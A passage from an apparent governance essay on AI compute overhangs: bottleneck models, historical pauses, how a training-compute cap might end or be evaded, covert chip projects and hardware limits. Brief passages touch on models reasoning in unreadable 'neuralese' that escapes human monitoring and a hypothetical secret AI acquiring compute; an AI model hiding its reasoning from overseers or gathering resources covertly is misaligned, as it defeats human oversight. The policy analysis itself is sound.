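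Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace the other, and α is the weight on compute. When ρ is below zero, a shortage of compute puts a ceiling on progress no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. With α at one half, the ceiling relative to today's speed is:

| ρ | Highest speed on today's chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2× |
| −0.4 | 6× |
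| −0.2 | 32× |
| −0.1 | 1,024× |
| 0 | no ceiling |

Epoch AI has argued that a shortage of compute could end a software-only takeoff early. It cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of −0.4, and thought that at this value the takeoff would stop before software efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to takeoff. They usually describe the short run, before firms have reorganised around the input they have more of. They also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas takeoff might change it by many orders of magnitude. Finally, they measure the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers would also become smarter and faster.

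Davidson's other replies are about AI itself. Better algorithms reduce the compute each test needs, so a fixed number of chips can run more experiments. Researchers might also learn more from small experiments, stop bad ones early, or improve the software around a model without any large experiments. On balance, he thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. At those values, the ceiling has little effect until research labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. He tentatively gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute would grow by five orders of magnitude within a year on fixed hardware.

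METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is at one extreme, with ρ set at zero and so no hard ceiling. The model by Whitfill and colleagues, which has no term for researchers, is at the other. The AI Futures Project falls between them, estimating that unlimited coding labour alone could raise research effort about 15-fold, with a 90% interval of 2 to about 200. In its model, improvements in research taste can take progress beyond that limit, and simulated takeoffs range from ones that last a few months to ones that fizzle out and need more chips to continue.

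Compute bottlenecks are less reassuring if developers have a large reserve of chips. In the constant-elasticity formula, multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies research speed by ten, whatever the value of ρ. Once AI does the research, chips supply both the labour and the experiments, so a tenfold larger fleet would raise a ceiling of six times today's speed to sixty times, before any allowance for duplicated work or serial time. A stronger bottleneck limits what developers can do on today's chips, so a large reserve would make more difference. Davidson makes the same point about Plan A, arguing that the accumulated chips could create a fast takeoff that compute shortages would otherwise have prevented.

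If labour replaces compute easily, takeoff could be fast with or without a reserve of chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* forecast takeoff on a fixed stock of chips, and gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one. In this model, extra chips mostly speed up the fast phase without adding much progress to it. For example, ten years of progress might take six months instead of twelve. Software improvements would then get harder to find, slowing progress, so the first full year might bring eleven years of progress instead of ten.

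### What the data can settle

Evidence on whether compute can substitute for researchers is limited. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per researcher, the two are probably substitutes.

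In the simplest version of this test, researchers and compute are substitutes. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, and any value above 1 means that a shortage of one input needn't hold back progress. Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of frontier models. If useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, progress depends on how many such experiments a company can afford, and each one has become more expensive. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without more large experiments.

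Both results come from only 27 observations. The data on experiments are especially weak, because Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much compute as its final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the second result.

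Davidson argues that if the large-experiment theory were true, algorithmic progress should already have slowed. The biggest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen for a decade, yet algorithms kept improving. This is strong evidence against the strictest version of the theory, but weaker evidence against the milder claim that large experiments help a lot. Over the same years, companies hired many more researchers and gave AI a growing share of their chips, which may have made up for the fall in large experiments.

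Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI improvements already speed up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or staff. They calculate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capability index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Reports from AI engineers imply about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure seems to be rising. As long as it stays below 15%, sustained acceleration depends on growing inputs, and chips can grow faster than any other input.

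If large experiments are the bottleneck, a growth cap would ease it. The number of frontier-sized experiments that the world's chips could support would grow in proportion to the gap, about tenfold in five years. Algorithms for models of the permitted size might then improve faster than without the cap. If the cap ended and a developer made its largest run ten times bigger, its chips could support only a tenth as many experiments at the new size, so research on the next generation of algorithms might slow just after the jump in training compute.

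## Past restrictions and how a cap might end

All these estimates of a jump come from models of AI or from small experiments. History could also provide evidence, if a law or a war ever held back another technology while the things it depended on kept improving. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts searched for such cases in 2023.

### The search for a precedent

Heninger started from a hypothetical five-year worldwide ban on all AI progress that then ends completely. If progress then caught up, capabilities would rise quickly until they rejoined the old trend. He looked for the same pattern in other technologies: a clear trend, a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. The pause had to have an outside cause, such as a war or a regulation, and the rapid growth had to come from a better input, such as better chips in the case of AI.

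He used two collections of data. The Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database has 135 entries, most of which track both cost and production over time. An earlier AI Impacts project on sudden technological jumps has 21 case studies. He looked at several hundred graphs in all, as well as technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again, but found no good example.

The land speed record came closest to an overhang. It stopped rising in 1939, when the war turned industry to other work. Engines kept improving, but private buyers could not easily get a jet engine until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 entered service. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963, and the record then rose extremely fast for two years. It did not quite reach the trend line that Heninger extrapolated from 1920–1940, and another pause followed. Record attempts cost tens of millions of dollars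 at most. Heninger suspected that in a more important field someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner, making progress smoother.

Optical cables fit the expected pattern best, but their pause had a technical cause. The fourth generation of cable needed three major changes at once, while most generations needed one. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast, as each design reached its limits and a new one replaced it.

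Prohibition in the United States, from 1920 to 1933, did have an outside cause, and industry in general improved while it lasted. Heninger could not find comparable figures for alcohol production costs before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

He also considered nuclear power, whose construction costs were falling in the 1960s until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Supporters argue that lighter rules could cut costs tenfold, but nobody expects a millionfold cut, which is roughly what the 1960s trend would have produced if it had continued to the present.

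The negative result is weaker than it seems for a search of several hundred graphs. A relevant case is one in which an outside force stopped a technology, its inputs kept improving, and the force then disappeared. Among the examples Heninger discusses, only the land speed record and Prohibition come close. The land speed record did surge, but there isn't enough data to tell whether the same happened after Prohibition. His search is good evidence that such pauses are rare, but it provides little evidence about what usually follows one.

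### Warships between the wars

A reader of Heninger's essay proposed another case, the naval treaties that began with the Washington conference of 1921–22. They limited the building of battleships until 1936, while aircraft and engines kept improving. By the reader's count, the United States added 141 aircraft carriers but only ten battleships during the Second World War. Its navy's total tonnage grew almost sixfold, from just under 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945.

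Heninger had not considered this case, so he found tonnage figures for many navies from 1865 to 2011. They seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but not for the other great powers. He stopped trusting the figures after consulting Bean, who writes the naval history blog *Naval Gazing*. They mixed warships with supply ships and active ships with reserves, had some well-known dates wrong, and at some points seemed to be off by a factor of ten. He found no other dataset for the period that was accurate to within a factor of two.

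Heninger also doubted that accurate figures would settle much, because the size of an industrial country's navy depends mostly on how threatened it feels, and therefore on how much of its income it spends on ships. He allowed that the US Navy may have had something like an overhang, but he thought the causes were different and kept his conclusion. Another participant pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and that without the war it would not have had more than 30 large carriers in 1945, even if the treaties had never existed.

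The naval treaties are more useful as evidence of how countries behave under a limit. The United States got more performance out of each permitted ton, Britain used a loophole, Italy understated the weight of its ships, and Japan left. Under a cap on FLOP, AI developers could similarly improve their algorithms, split a training run into parts that each fall below the limit, or misreport a run's size, and their government could withdraw from the agreement.

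### Whether AI is different

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts blog argued that other technologies might be poor guides to how AI would respond to a pause. Many of them are limited mainly by research into the technology itself, so pausing that research doesn't create room for faster progress afterward. AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper even if frontier development paused.

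Heninger had partly answered this in his essay. AI is one of the main markets for GPUs and the only market for Google's TPUs, so he expected a pause to slow chip progress too. But he made an exception for technologies that account for little of the demand for their main input, as fast cars did for jet engines. A growth cap fits that exception quite well, because final training runs occupy at most about a tenth of the chip fleet and customers would keep paying for most of the rest. Heninger also argued that a ban drives away investors and talent, and that talent is slower to return. That should matter less under a growth cap, because companies could still release a better model every year.

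The objection goes too far if it treats compute as the only bottleneck. Compute probably accounts for between a fifth and a half of AI progress, and most other research can continue under a growth cap. A capped AI industry would therefore resemble the land speed record more than it resembles most of Heninger's graphs. But only a few enthusiasts pursued that record, using borrowed engines, so it can't be used to estimate how large the surge would be, and measurements of AI itself are a better guide.

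### Graphics chips before 2022

AI has a partial precedent of its own in the untapped resources available when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, which Steve Newman describes in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (May 2026). Chipmakers were producing close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, which need the same kind of mass arithmetic as language models. Factories could also switch from other chips to GPUs, and designers could quickly adapt GPUs to AI. Newman credits these reserves with much of a thousandfold increase in the world's AI computing capacity since the start of 2022.

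That figure looks high. Epoch AI's older series, in which capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, implies a nearly 200-fold increase by the time Newman wrote. By either estimate, an industry built for one purpose switched to another very quickly once doing so was profitable.

It still isn't a test of a cap, because no rule had kept companies from training larger models on those chips. They lacked a good enough reason to spend the money, so this was an overhang in the older sense of the word. Most of the increase also came from new production rather than from gaming cards people already owned. The compute used to train leading models had been growing about fivefold a year since well before ChatGPT, and the reserve of manufacturing capacity helped that trend continue but didn't produce a jump above it.

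Developers leaving a cap would be better prepared than the companies of 2022, because they would already own or rent the chips, have software that runs on them, and know what a larger model is worth. They could respond in months rather than the years those companies needed.

### Ways for a cap to end

A reserve of chips produces a jump only if the cap ends suddenly or somebody evades it. Stein-Perlman's post for AI Impacts lists several ways a cap on training compute could end. It could expire without the government extending it, or meet a condition for ending that was written into the law. Legislators could repeal it because opinion had changed or a foreign rival had pulled ahead, or a court could rule it illegal.

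Heninger thought a sudden and complete end was unlikely. Governments find it easier to pass a regulation than to repeal one. When a temporary ban nears its end, the coalition that won it usually still exists, and the industry that opposes it has less money than before. Some restrictions also give way to milder ones. In 1974 American scientists suspended experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A year later the Asilomar conference replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than they were before 1974.

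These arguments concern domestic regulation. Arms treaties have ended more abruptly, and each suspension or withdrawal described here took only one government's decision. Chatham House traces the decline of nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia to President George W. Bush's 2002 decision to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States later suspended its part in the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles, after years of concern about Russian violations. Russia suspended New START in 2023 because it no longer wanted American inspectors at its sites, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without talks on a successor.

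An American cap would also be vulnerable to domestic opposition. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Dave Friedman stresses that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and budgets, courts rule on property and constitutional claims, and formal treaties need the Senate's consent. He presents these as obstacles to creating a slowdown, but opponents could use most of the same institutions to undo one.

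### What each ending would release

The size of the jump depends on who gets to use the reserve. The table is based on the chips that existed at the end of 2025, assuming a cap at that time equal to the compute used to train Grok 4. The multiples are theoretical maximums that don't account for unsuitable chips or slow networks.

| How the cap ends | Warning | Who could use the reserve | Largest run, relative to the limit |
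|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled expiry | Years | Every developer | 9–25× for each of the five leading labs |
| Repeal | Months | Every developer in that country | 9–25× each |
| Court ruling | A lawsuit, but no certain date | Every developer in that country | 9–25× each |
| Alarm about a rival | Little | Perhaps several labs together, under government orders | Up to about 90× |
| Treaty breakdown | Little | Every developer on all sides | 9–25× each, or more if governments pool chips |
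| Evasion | None | One hidden project | About 1× with 0.5% of the fleet |
| Gradual relaxation | Years | Every developer, in stages | Whatever each stage allows |

If the fleet grows 2.5-fold a year, the limit grows 1.58-fold a year, and each developer or evader keeps its share of the fleet, every multiple except the last is ten times larger after five years.

A scheduled expiry may be more dangerous than it seems, because the long warning could let developers all prepare for the same date and start their largest runs in the same week. A surprise repeal releases the same chips, but companies are less ready to use them. A court ruling against the cap falls somewhere in between, especially if a developer brought the case and prepared for a win.

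Alarm about a rival, which Stein-Perlman calls a Sputnik moment, could end the cap and release the largest reserve of unused compute. Of the possible endings, this is the most likely to make a government merge the chip fleets of competing companies. At the end of 2025, the combined chips of the five leading labs could have supported a training run nearly 90 times the size of Grok 4's. If only one country has a cap, foreign developers keep growing outside it, so a Sputnik moment becomes more likely the longer the cap lasts.

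Repeal would probably also restart a race between developers. While a cap holds, slower developers have time to reach the permitted size, so several companies could be close to one another when it ends. A company in that position would find it harder to leave part of its reserve unused than one with a large lead would.

Ending a cap when developers meet a safety condition, such as passing a set of tests, frees the same chips for larger training runs as a repeal. If the tests are good, this would be better than a repeal because regulators would have evidence that the next models could be controlled. But tests on models of the permitted size may not cover what a model 25 times larger can do.

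### How much an evader could use

Half a percent of the working fleet at the end of 2025 was about 80,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than a training run the size of Grok 4's would need to finish in three and a half months. An evader could run those chips for a year and reach about four times Grok 4's compute, but a limit that rises 58% a year would pass that in three years. An evader with a fixed stock of chips would therefore fall behind under a growth cap, but not under a permanent freeze.

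An evader that keeps taking half a percent of a growing fleet does much better. After five years at 2.5-fold growth, it could train at eleven times the legal limit. A training run at the limit would by then need only about 0.04% of the world's chips, down from 0.4%. Stein-Perlman argued that any fixed threshold gets harder to monitor as total compute grows, although monitoring may also improve. A cap that rises more slowly than the fleet has a milder version of this problem.

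Smuggling despite export controls on AI chips gives some idea of how much hardware can escape supervision. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. The median is about 3% of all AI chips sold by then and roughly a third of China's total compute. The smuggled chips could have supported a single training run with about nine times as much compute as Grok 4's.

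Smuggling chips differs from running a secret training project. The chips went to China over several years, and their users had to hide them from American officials but not necessarily from their own government. For a secret project, someone would still have to gather the chips in a few places with enough power and fast networks. Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is about 3.6 times half a percent of the fleet, so assuming half a percent means assuming much better supervision than export controls have had.

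Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight and verified compliance has declined for thirty years. A growth cap that relied on companies to report their own FLOP would be closer to the agreements without oversight than to one with inspectors in the data centres.

### How long a slowdown might hold

The most detailed estimates of how such an agreement might fail accompany *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario that contains Plan A. They assume a deal that includes inspectors and limits on both training and algorithms. One forecaster puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or degrades significantly within ten years at about 50%. Another's median estimate is that a competent covert Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. A third puts the chance that a covert project overtakes development under the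 deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to act, at about 20%.

The 50% chance of breakdown over ten years is a judgement based partly on treaties. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, cites START and New START, which together lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which lasted barely two years. The 50% figure falls between these precedents, but with so few treaties to go on, one could defend a number well above or below it. If the risk is constant, 50% over ten years means about a 7% chance of failure each year and a 30% chance over five years. Not all of these failures would release the whole reserve, since the 50% includes deals that weaken without collapsing.

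The covert-project figures have more modelling behind them. The forecasters first ask how many chips a government could hide. Large data centres are hard to conceal because they are big and use a lot of power, and investigators could trace most of the other chips through the records of Nvidia and TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced chips. Alexander reports that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips by these methods. The 1.5% they would miss is three times the median estimate for a covert project, perhaps because 1.5% is the most a government could hide and the median is what one would probably manage.

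The covert project's speed depends on how many chips it has and how many algorithms leak to it. In one branch of the scenario, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million, around half of which do AI research. Alexander cites an estimate that, with so few chips, the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One forecaster thinks that if companies had to publish all their research, a covert project could use about 38% of total progress.

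Finally, somebody might discover the project. The team's model gives about a 10% chance that such a project develops AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The 20% figure is higher because it is an overall judgement that also covers projects merely on course to overtake the deal. Both are estimates that depend on how much the model gets wrong.

Readers of the scenario disagreed about the danger of cheating. One put the chance that espionage would expose a covert project above 70%, and added that most of the project's GPUs might fail after about five years and be hard to replace. Another thought each government would gain from AI somewhat more powerful than the deal allowed, so fear of AI alone would not stop either from cheating.

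The forecaster who gave the 20% estimate considers a breakdown a larger risk than a successful covert project. He expects slightly better outcomes from a breakdown, but the difference is too small to offset its higher probability. The chip numbers also support this view, because a breakdown lets every developer use its own chips, while a covert project has only those it managed to hide.

The danger of a breakdown also depends on whether the chips still exist. Plan A includes arrangements to destroy much of the new compute if the deal fails. One reader of *AI 2040* proposed dismantling the most advanced chip factories and their equipment at the start, so that if the deal collapsed, the world would need 10 to 20 years to train frontier models again. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but warned that a hidden stock of 100,000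 GPUs would matter much more in a world with few other GPUs.

### Leaving a cap in stages

Stein-Perlman advised governments to plan what comes after a ceiling before they impose it, for example safety audits of large training runs or a limit that keeps rising. If the limit rises by e orders of magnitude a year during the exit and the developer's chips grow by h, a gap of G orders of magnitude closes in

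T = G / (e − h)

years. Suppose that on the day a cap would have ended, a leading developer could train a model with 32 times the permitted compute, a gap of 1.5 OOM. Spending on chips has levelled off, so the developer's capacity grows 1.6-fold a year, or 0.2 OOM. Regulators raise the limit by 0.7 OOM a year, about the fivefold pace at which training runs grew before the cap. The gap then closes in three years.

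| Years since the exit began | Permitted run | Largest run the developer's chips could support | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 32× | 32× |
| 1 | 5× | 50× | 10× |
| 2 | 25× | 80× | 3× |
| 3 | 126× | 126× | none |

If compute and algorithms contribute equally to progress, AI would advance at about its uncapped pace during those three years. If algorithms improved as usual, a developer that made the whole 32-fold jump in a single six-month run would advance at about 2.6 times that pace during the run. Regulators could also raise the limit by half every three months instead of fivefold once a year, which would leave them time to test each new generation of models and stop the increases if the results were bad.

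The length of the exit depends heavily on how fast the developer's fleet grows. If the fleet were still growing 2.5-fold a year, the same exit would take five years. If regulators also held the increases to 0.5 OOM a year, it would take fifteen years, and few governments could promise to keep a schedule that long. In every case, the limit would stop constraining a developer sooner if it needed many of its chips for customers and experiments.

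Lifting the cap in stages would also slow a takeoff that had already begun, because developers could not enlarge their training runs all at once. However, they could still run extra experiments and more copies of existing models.

The main weakness of a staged exit is that somebody has to stay in charge of it. If the agreement collapses a year into the example, developers still have a tenfold reserve. Legislators could make this less likely by writing the stages into the original law, so that an expiry date starts the exit instead of ending the limit. A court that strikes down a cap could delay the effect of its ruling. A treaty could require notice before withdrawal and keep the limit in force during the notice period, but a government leaving because it fears a rival has little reason to wait.

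## The case for and against limiting the number of chips

A hardware cap would limit total computing power, or the number of chips that companies make or install, regardless of their use. It would keep much of the reserve of chips from building up, whereas staged exits, notice periods and inspections are meant to control what people do with a reserve that already exists. If an agreement then collapsed, developers would have less spare hardware for larger training runs, experiments or automated researchers. But the cap would also restrict ordinary customers and safety research, which a cap on training-compute growth barely affects.

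### What regulators would count

A limit on chip production is probably the easiest kind to check, because so few companies can make the parts. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate production of the fast memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

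A limit on installed capacity is harder to check, because inspectors must also find the chips that companies already own. A limit on the total operations that chips perform would leave idle machines in place, so it would do little to shrink the reserve.

The effect of a limit also depends on how chips are counted. If regulators counted physical chips, computing power would keep growing as each generation got faster. One of Google's TPUv7 chips does the work of more than two H100s. Counting in H100-equivalents avoids this problem, though it ignores differences in memory and networking.

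Suppose companies install 24 million H100-equivalents in 2026, bringing the working fleet to 40 million by the end of the year, and each chip lasts five years. If production were capped at 24 million a year, the fleet would level off at 120 million. If the fleet were capped at 40 million instead, maintaining it would take only 8 million replacements a year, a third of the number installed in 2026. The table combines these rules with a growth cap of 0.2 OOM a year, which lets the largest training run grow tenfold in five years.

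| Hardware rule | Fleet after five years | Gap between fleet and permitted run, relative to today |
|---|---|---|
| None, fleet grows 2.5-fold a year | almost 100× | 10× |
| None, spending levels off after two years | 27× | 3× |
| Production held at the 2026 rate | 3× | 0.3× |
| Fleet held at its present size | 1× | 0.1× |

Even the loosest of these limits would make the gap shrink, but closing it would take many years. At the end of 2025, the fleet could in theory support a training run 230 times the size of Grok 4's. If the fleet stopped growing, a training cap rising 0.2 OOM a year would take about 12 years to catch up.

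Freezing the chip fleet would also remove most of the extra danger during takeoff. If a growth cap alone delayed takeoff by 2.7 years, the fleet could grow 12-fold and make takeoff five or six times as fast. With a freeze, developers would start takeoff with roughly the chips they have today.

### A treaty with an optional production limit

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that combines a training limit with control of the chips. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a five-hundredth of the compute used to train Grok 4. Inspectors would have to approve any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Within 120 days, owners would have to register every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold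 and about two years to reach the upper one, so a small unregistered cluster would be of little use for cheating.

This design permits a very large overhang. The chip fleet of late 2025 could in theory do 120,000 times the permitted amount of training in three and a half months, or one run of the permitted size in little more than a minute. The draft therefore depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are and how they are used.

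The agreement does not stop companies from making more AI chips. The coalition would track each new chip from the factory to a registered site, and a factory that it couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Under one paragraph, the agreement's Executive Council "may impose limits on total annual production of AI chips". Such limits would leave room for replacements and modest expansion while preventing a stockpile that would help a country break out of the agreement. But the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and acts by consensus, so either country could block a production limit.

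Coalition members could normally sell one another chips, but selling chipmaking equipment would need the council's approval. Scher and colleagues reason that chips last a few years, while a country that acquired factories and then left the agreement could make chips for many years. They also consider a complete ban on new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. A ban would lower the risk of smuggling but give up the chips' value in permitted uses, and inspectors would still have to check that factories weren't making any.

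Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping existing chips might leave too little time to stop a country that broke the agreement. If governments decommissioned the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive design because it lets people keep using existing models, and they expect strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules to compensate for the shorter response time. That expectation is a political judgement, and the design leaves a production limit to be negotiated later.

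### Why Plan A would build more chips

The AI Futures Project reached a different conclusion in *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim of *AI 2040* as delaying superintelligence to 2040. Under its Plan A, software progress slows, but the world's stock of compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year from 2030 to 2033, twice as fast as it grows now. After that, it grows by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

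One reason is that guards and inspectors can watch a data centre, while an algorithm can leave in someone's head. One of the plan's authors estimates how much progress a covert project could use if companies had to publish their research. About 67% of progress in algorithms and data would leak, but only 10% of the progress that comes from training compute, because a thief would need the finished model itself. If a is the share of progress that comes from algorithms and data,

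share that leaks = 0.67a + 0.10(1 − a)

If progress comes equally from hardware and software, a covert project gets about 38% of it. If governments froze hardware and all further progress came from software, the project would get 67%. A hardware cap therefore makes openness more dangerous and secrecy more valuable. Strict secrecy could reduce the project's share of algorithmic progress to about 14%, but the same author thinks outsiders would then learn almost nothing that could help them judge safety.

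The other main reason is what the plan calls a "safety tax", the extra compute needed to get the same capability from a safer design. Many current models reason in words that people can monitor. A model might reason more efficiently in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read directly. An agreement could ban neuralese and let companies make up for the lost efficiency with more chips.

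This argument is weaker for training than it seems. A run the size of Grok 4's needs about 0.4% of the late-2025 chip fleet, so if safety measures made it need ten times the compute, it would still take only 4%. The argument is stronger for inference. If a model needs ten times the compute to run, the same chips can serve only a tenth as many customers or do a tenth as much safety research. Plan A relies on very large numbers of AI systems to help solve alignment, so it can't easily do without that capacity.

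Building more chips also makes inspection harder, as the plan acknowledges. To rule out a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, inspectors would have to account for 98.75% of a fleet of 40 million but 99.75% of a fleet of 200 million.

### Davidson's case for starting with software

Davidson doubts that governments would destroy the new compute if the deal failed, as Plan A requires. His essay for Forethought proposes the opposite order, in which governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, then let capabilities rise slowly through better software. Developers would begin with less capable systems that are easy to align and use them to help develop neuralese safely. Davidson argues that people will eventually have to learn to align systems that use neuralese, unless they want to keep a tempting technique banned for ever.

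He accepts that scaling through compute is probably safer for alignment, and that software is more likely to leak. Better security would help prevent leaks. Developers could also favour algorithms that work only at large scale, or design software and chips together so that the software runs badly on anyone else's hardware. These defences would be imperfect, but each would reduce what a small covert project could do with a stolen idea.

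Davidson argues mainly that a hardware freeze keeps options open. Nobody yet knows whether inspectors can detect violations quickly, whether governments can eliminate covert projects, or whether developers can stop algorithms from spreading. Governments can allow more chips if a freeze turns out to be too strict, but if they allow the build-out first and later discover that the safeguards don't work, they have to persuade owners to give up very valuable data centres and factories.

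The same difficulty would affect a switch from Plan A to a full shutdown, which the scenario calls Plan S. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who doubts that Plan A would work but thinks it might produce evidence that convinces leaders to choose Plan S. There could be far more chips to shut down by then.

However, governments can't make researchers forget a published algorithm, whereas they can dismantle a data centre, though at great cost. Adding chips later would also be slow, because new data centres and chip factories take years to build, and longer if the workforce has left. Davidson's argument therefore supports delaying Plan A's fivefold annual growth more strongly than it supports closing factories. Keeping production at its current rate would preserve the factories and their staff while governments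 found out whether verification worked.

How much the extra chips matter also depends on how dangerous takeoff would be without them. In one extreme case Davidson gives, an ordinary takeoff is already 99% likely to cause extinction, so making it much faster could hardly increase the risk. In the other, the risk is 10% and compute shortages would otherwise prevent a fast takeoff, so the stockpile could make things much worse. Davidson leans towards starting with software but isn't sure which approach is safer.

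### Restricting supply while algorithms advance

A participant who had worked on the scenario at Lightcone, which runs the LessWrong forum, proposed a version of Plan A called Plan A* in the discussion below the AI Futures Project's announcement. It keeps many parts of the original but heavily restricts the supply of compute instead of trying to stop algorithmic progress. Algorithms would still improve, but more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips. The participant thought that in many cases this alone might delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Another participant counted Plan A* among roughly five plans that could compete with the published one.

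Davidson would also limit hardware, but he wants governments to manage the pace of software. Plan A* relies more on the shortage of chips to do this, which makes the plan simpler to enforce because regulators don't have to decide which algorithms are dangerous.

One reader imagined how such decisions might go. An Indian company publishes a paper about a training dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model smarter, but complain that the paper is too vague to reproduce. The American safety institute has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints that a European model is biased against minorities and that an offshore data centre is harming fish. By the time a warning sign appears, companies in several countries have copied the method. The reader doubted that governments could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold this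 way, and was much more confident that they could control GPUs, factories and lithography machines.

The story is invented, but Plan A does face the problem it illustrates. Another participant added that suppressing algorithms while building chips makes any breakthrough more dangerous, because there is already plenty of hardware to run it on. If algorithms advance while hardware stays scarce, less hardware is available to run any single discovery.

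The claim of 15 to 30 years depends on how much a chip shortage would slow research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, and they would ban much AI research for that reason. A training run like Grok 4's takes about 70,000 H100-equivalents for three and a half months. If that requirement fell threefold a year, 16 would be enough in under eight years, and the cluster would be too small to need registering under the draft. For this to take 15 to 30 years instead, algorithmic progress would have to slow to between 1.3- and 1.75-fold a year. A more capable model would need more chips to begin with, so it would take longer to reach that point.

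Such a slowdown is possible, since many of the most important algorithms show their value only in large runs. But freezing the number of chips leaves developers all the chips they use today, and automated researchers could make better use of them. Plan A* might therefore need to reduce the number of chips, or reserve many of them for uses other than AI research, to gain as much time as its proposer hopes.

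*Introducing Plan A* raises a related objection to any very long slowdown. If better chips and algorithms eventually let academic hardware train a dangerous model, rival governments could no longer verify an agreement, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Small devices are less worrying for now. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and a regulator of AI chips could exempt phones and laptops.

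The proposal to dismantle the chip industry goes furthest. Governments would close factories, destroy many existing GPUs and the equipment used to make lithography machines, and disperse the teams that know how to build that equipment. Kokotajlo worried about hidden GPUs and imagined a scenario in which negotiations were still under way in 2040 while a covert project, after one or two orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress, came within a few years of automating AI research.

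The reader who preferred control of physical chips replied that a secret AI would have few resources in such a world. It would need to build robots, factories and more compute, which other countries would probably notice. Under Plan A, the owner of a secretly superior model might only have to seize a few percent of the existing clusters and connect the model to them. Both arguments are plausible, and Kokotajlo said the AI Futures Project's model didn't make the answer obvious.

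A reply to Davidson's essay on Forethought's dry tinder argument gives a different reason to concentrate on the factories. It argues that current language models learn too slowly to start a takeoff by themselves, but that their revenue pays for chips that would make some future discovery much more dangerous. On this view, limiting hardware makes sense even if nobody can predict when takeoff will come.

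### Lost services, safety research and national power

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, put spending on computing clusters by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion in 2026, or 2% of the country's output. A freeze would stop most of that spending, while a growth cap would let nearly all of it continue. A freeze would also affect every other user of AI chips, since the leading labs had less than 40% of the chips at the end of 2025.

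Semafor's commentary on Plan A argues that today's capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, but only with more data centres. On that view, a hardware cap would give up benefits from models already in use. Demand for AI was growing faster than supply in 2026, so a cap would probably raise prices, and customers with less money would lose access first.

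Better software would offset part of the loss. In one year the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as its raw computing power. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, a fixed set of chips could provide almost twice as much service each year as the year before. But some of the improvement probably came from new chips with faster memory, so software alone would deliver less.

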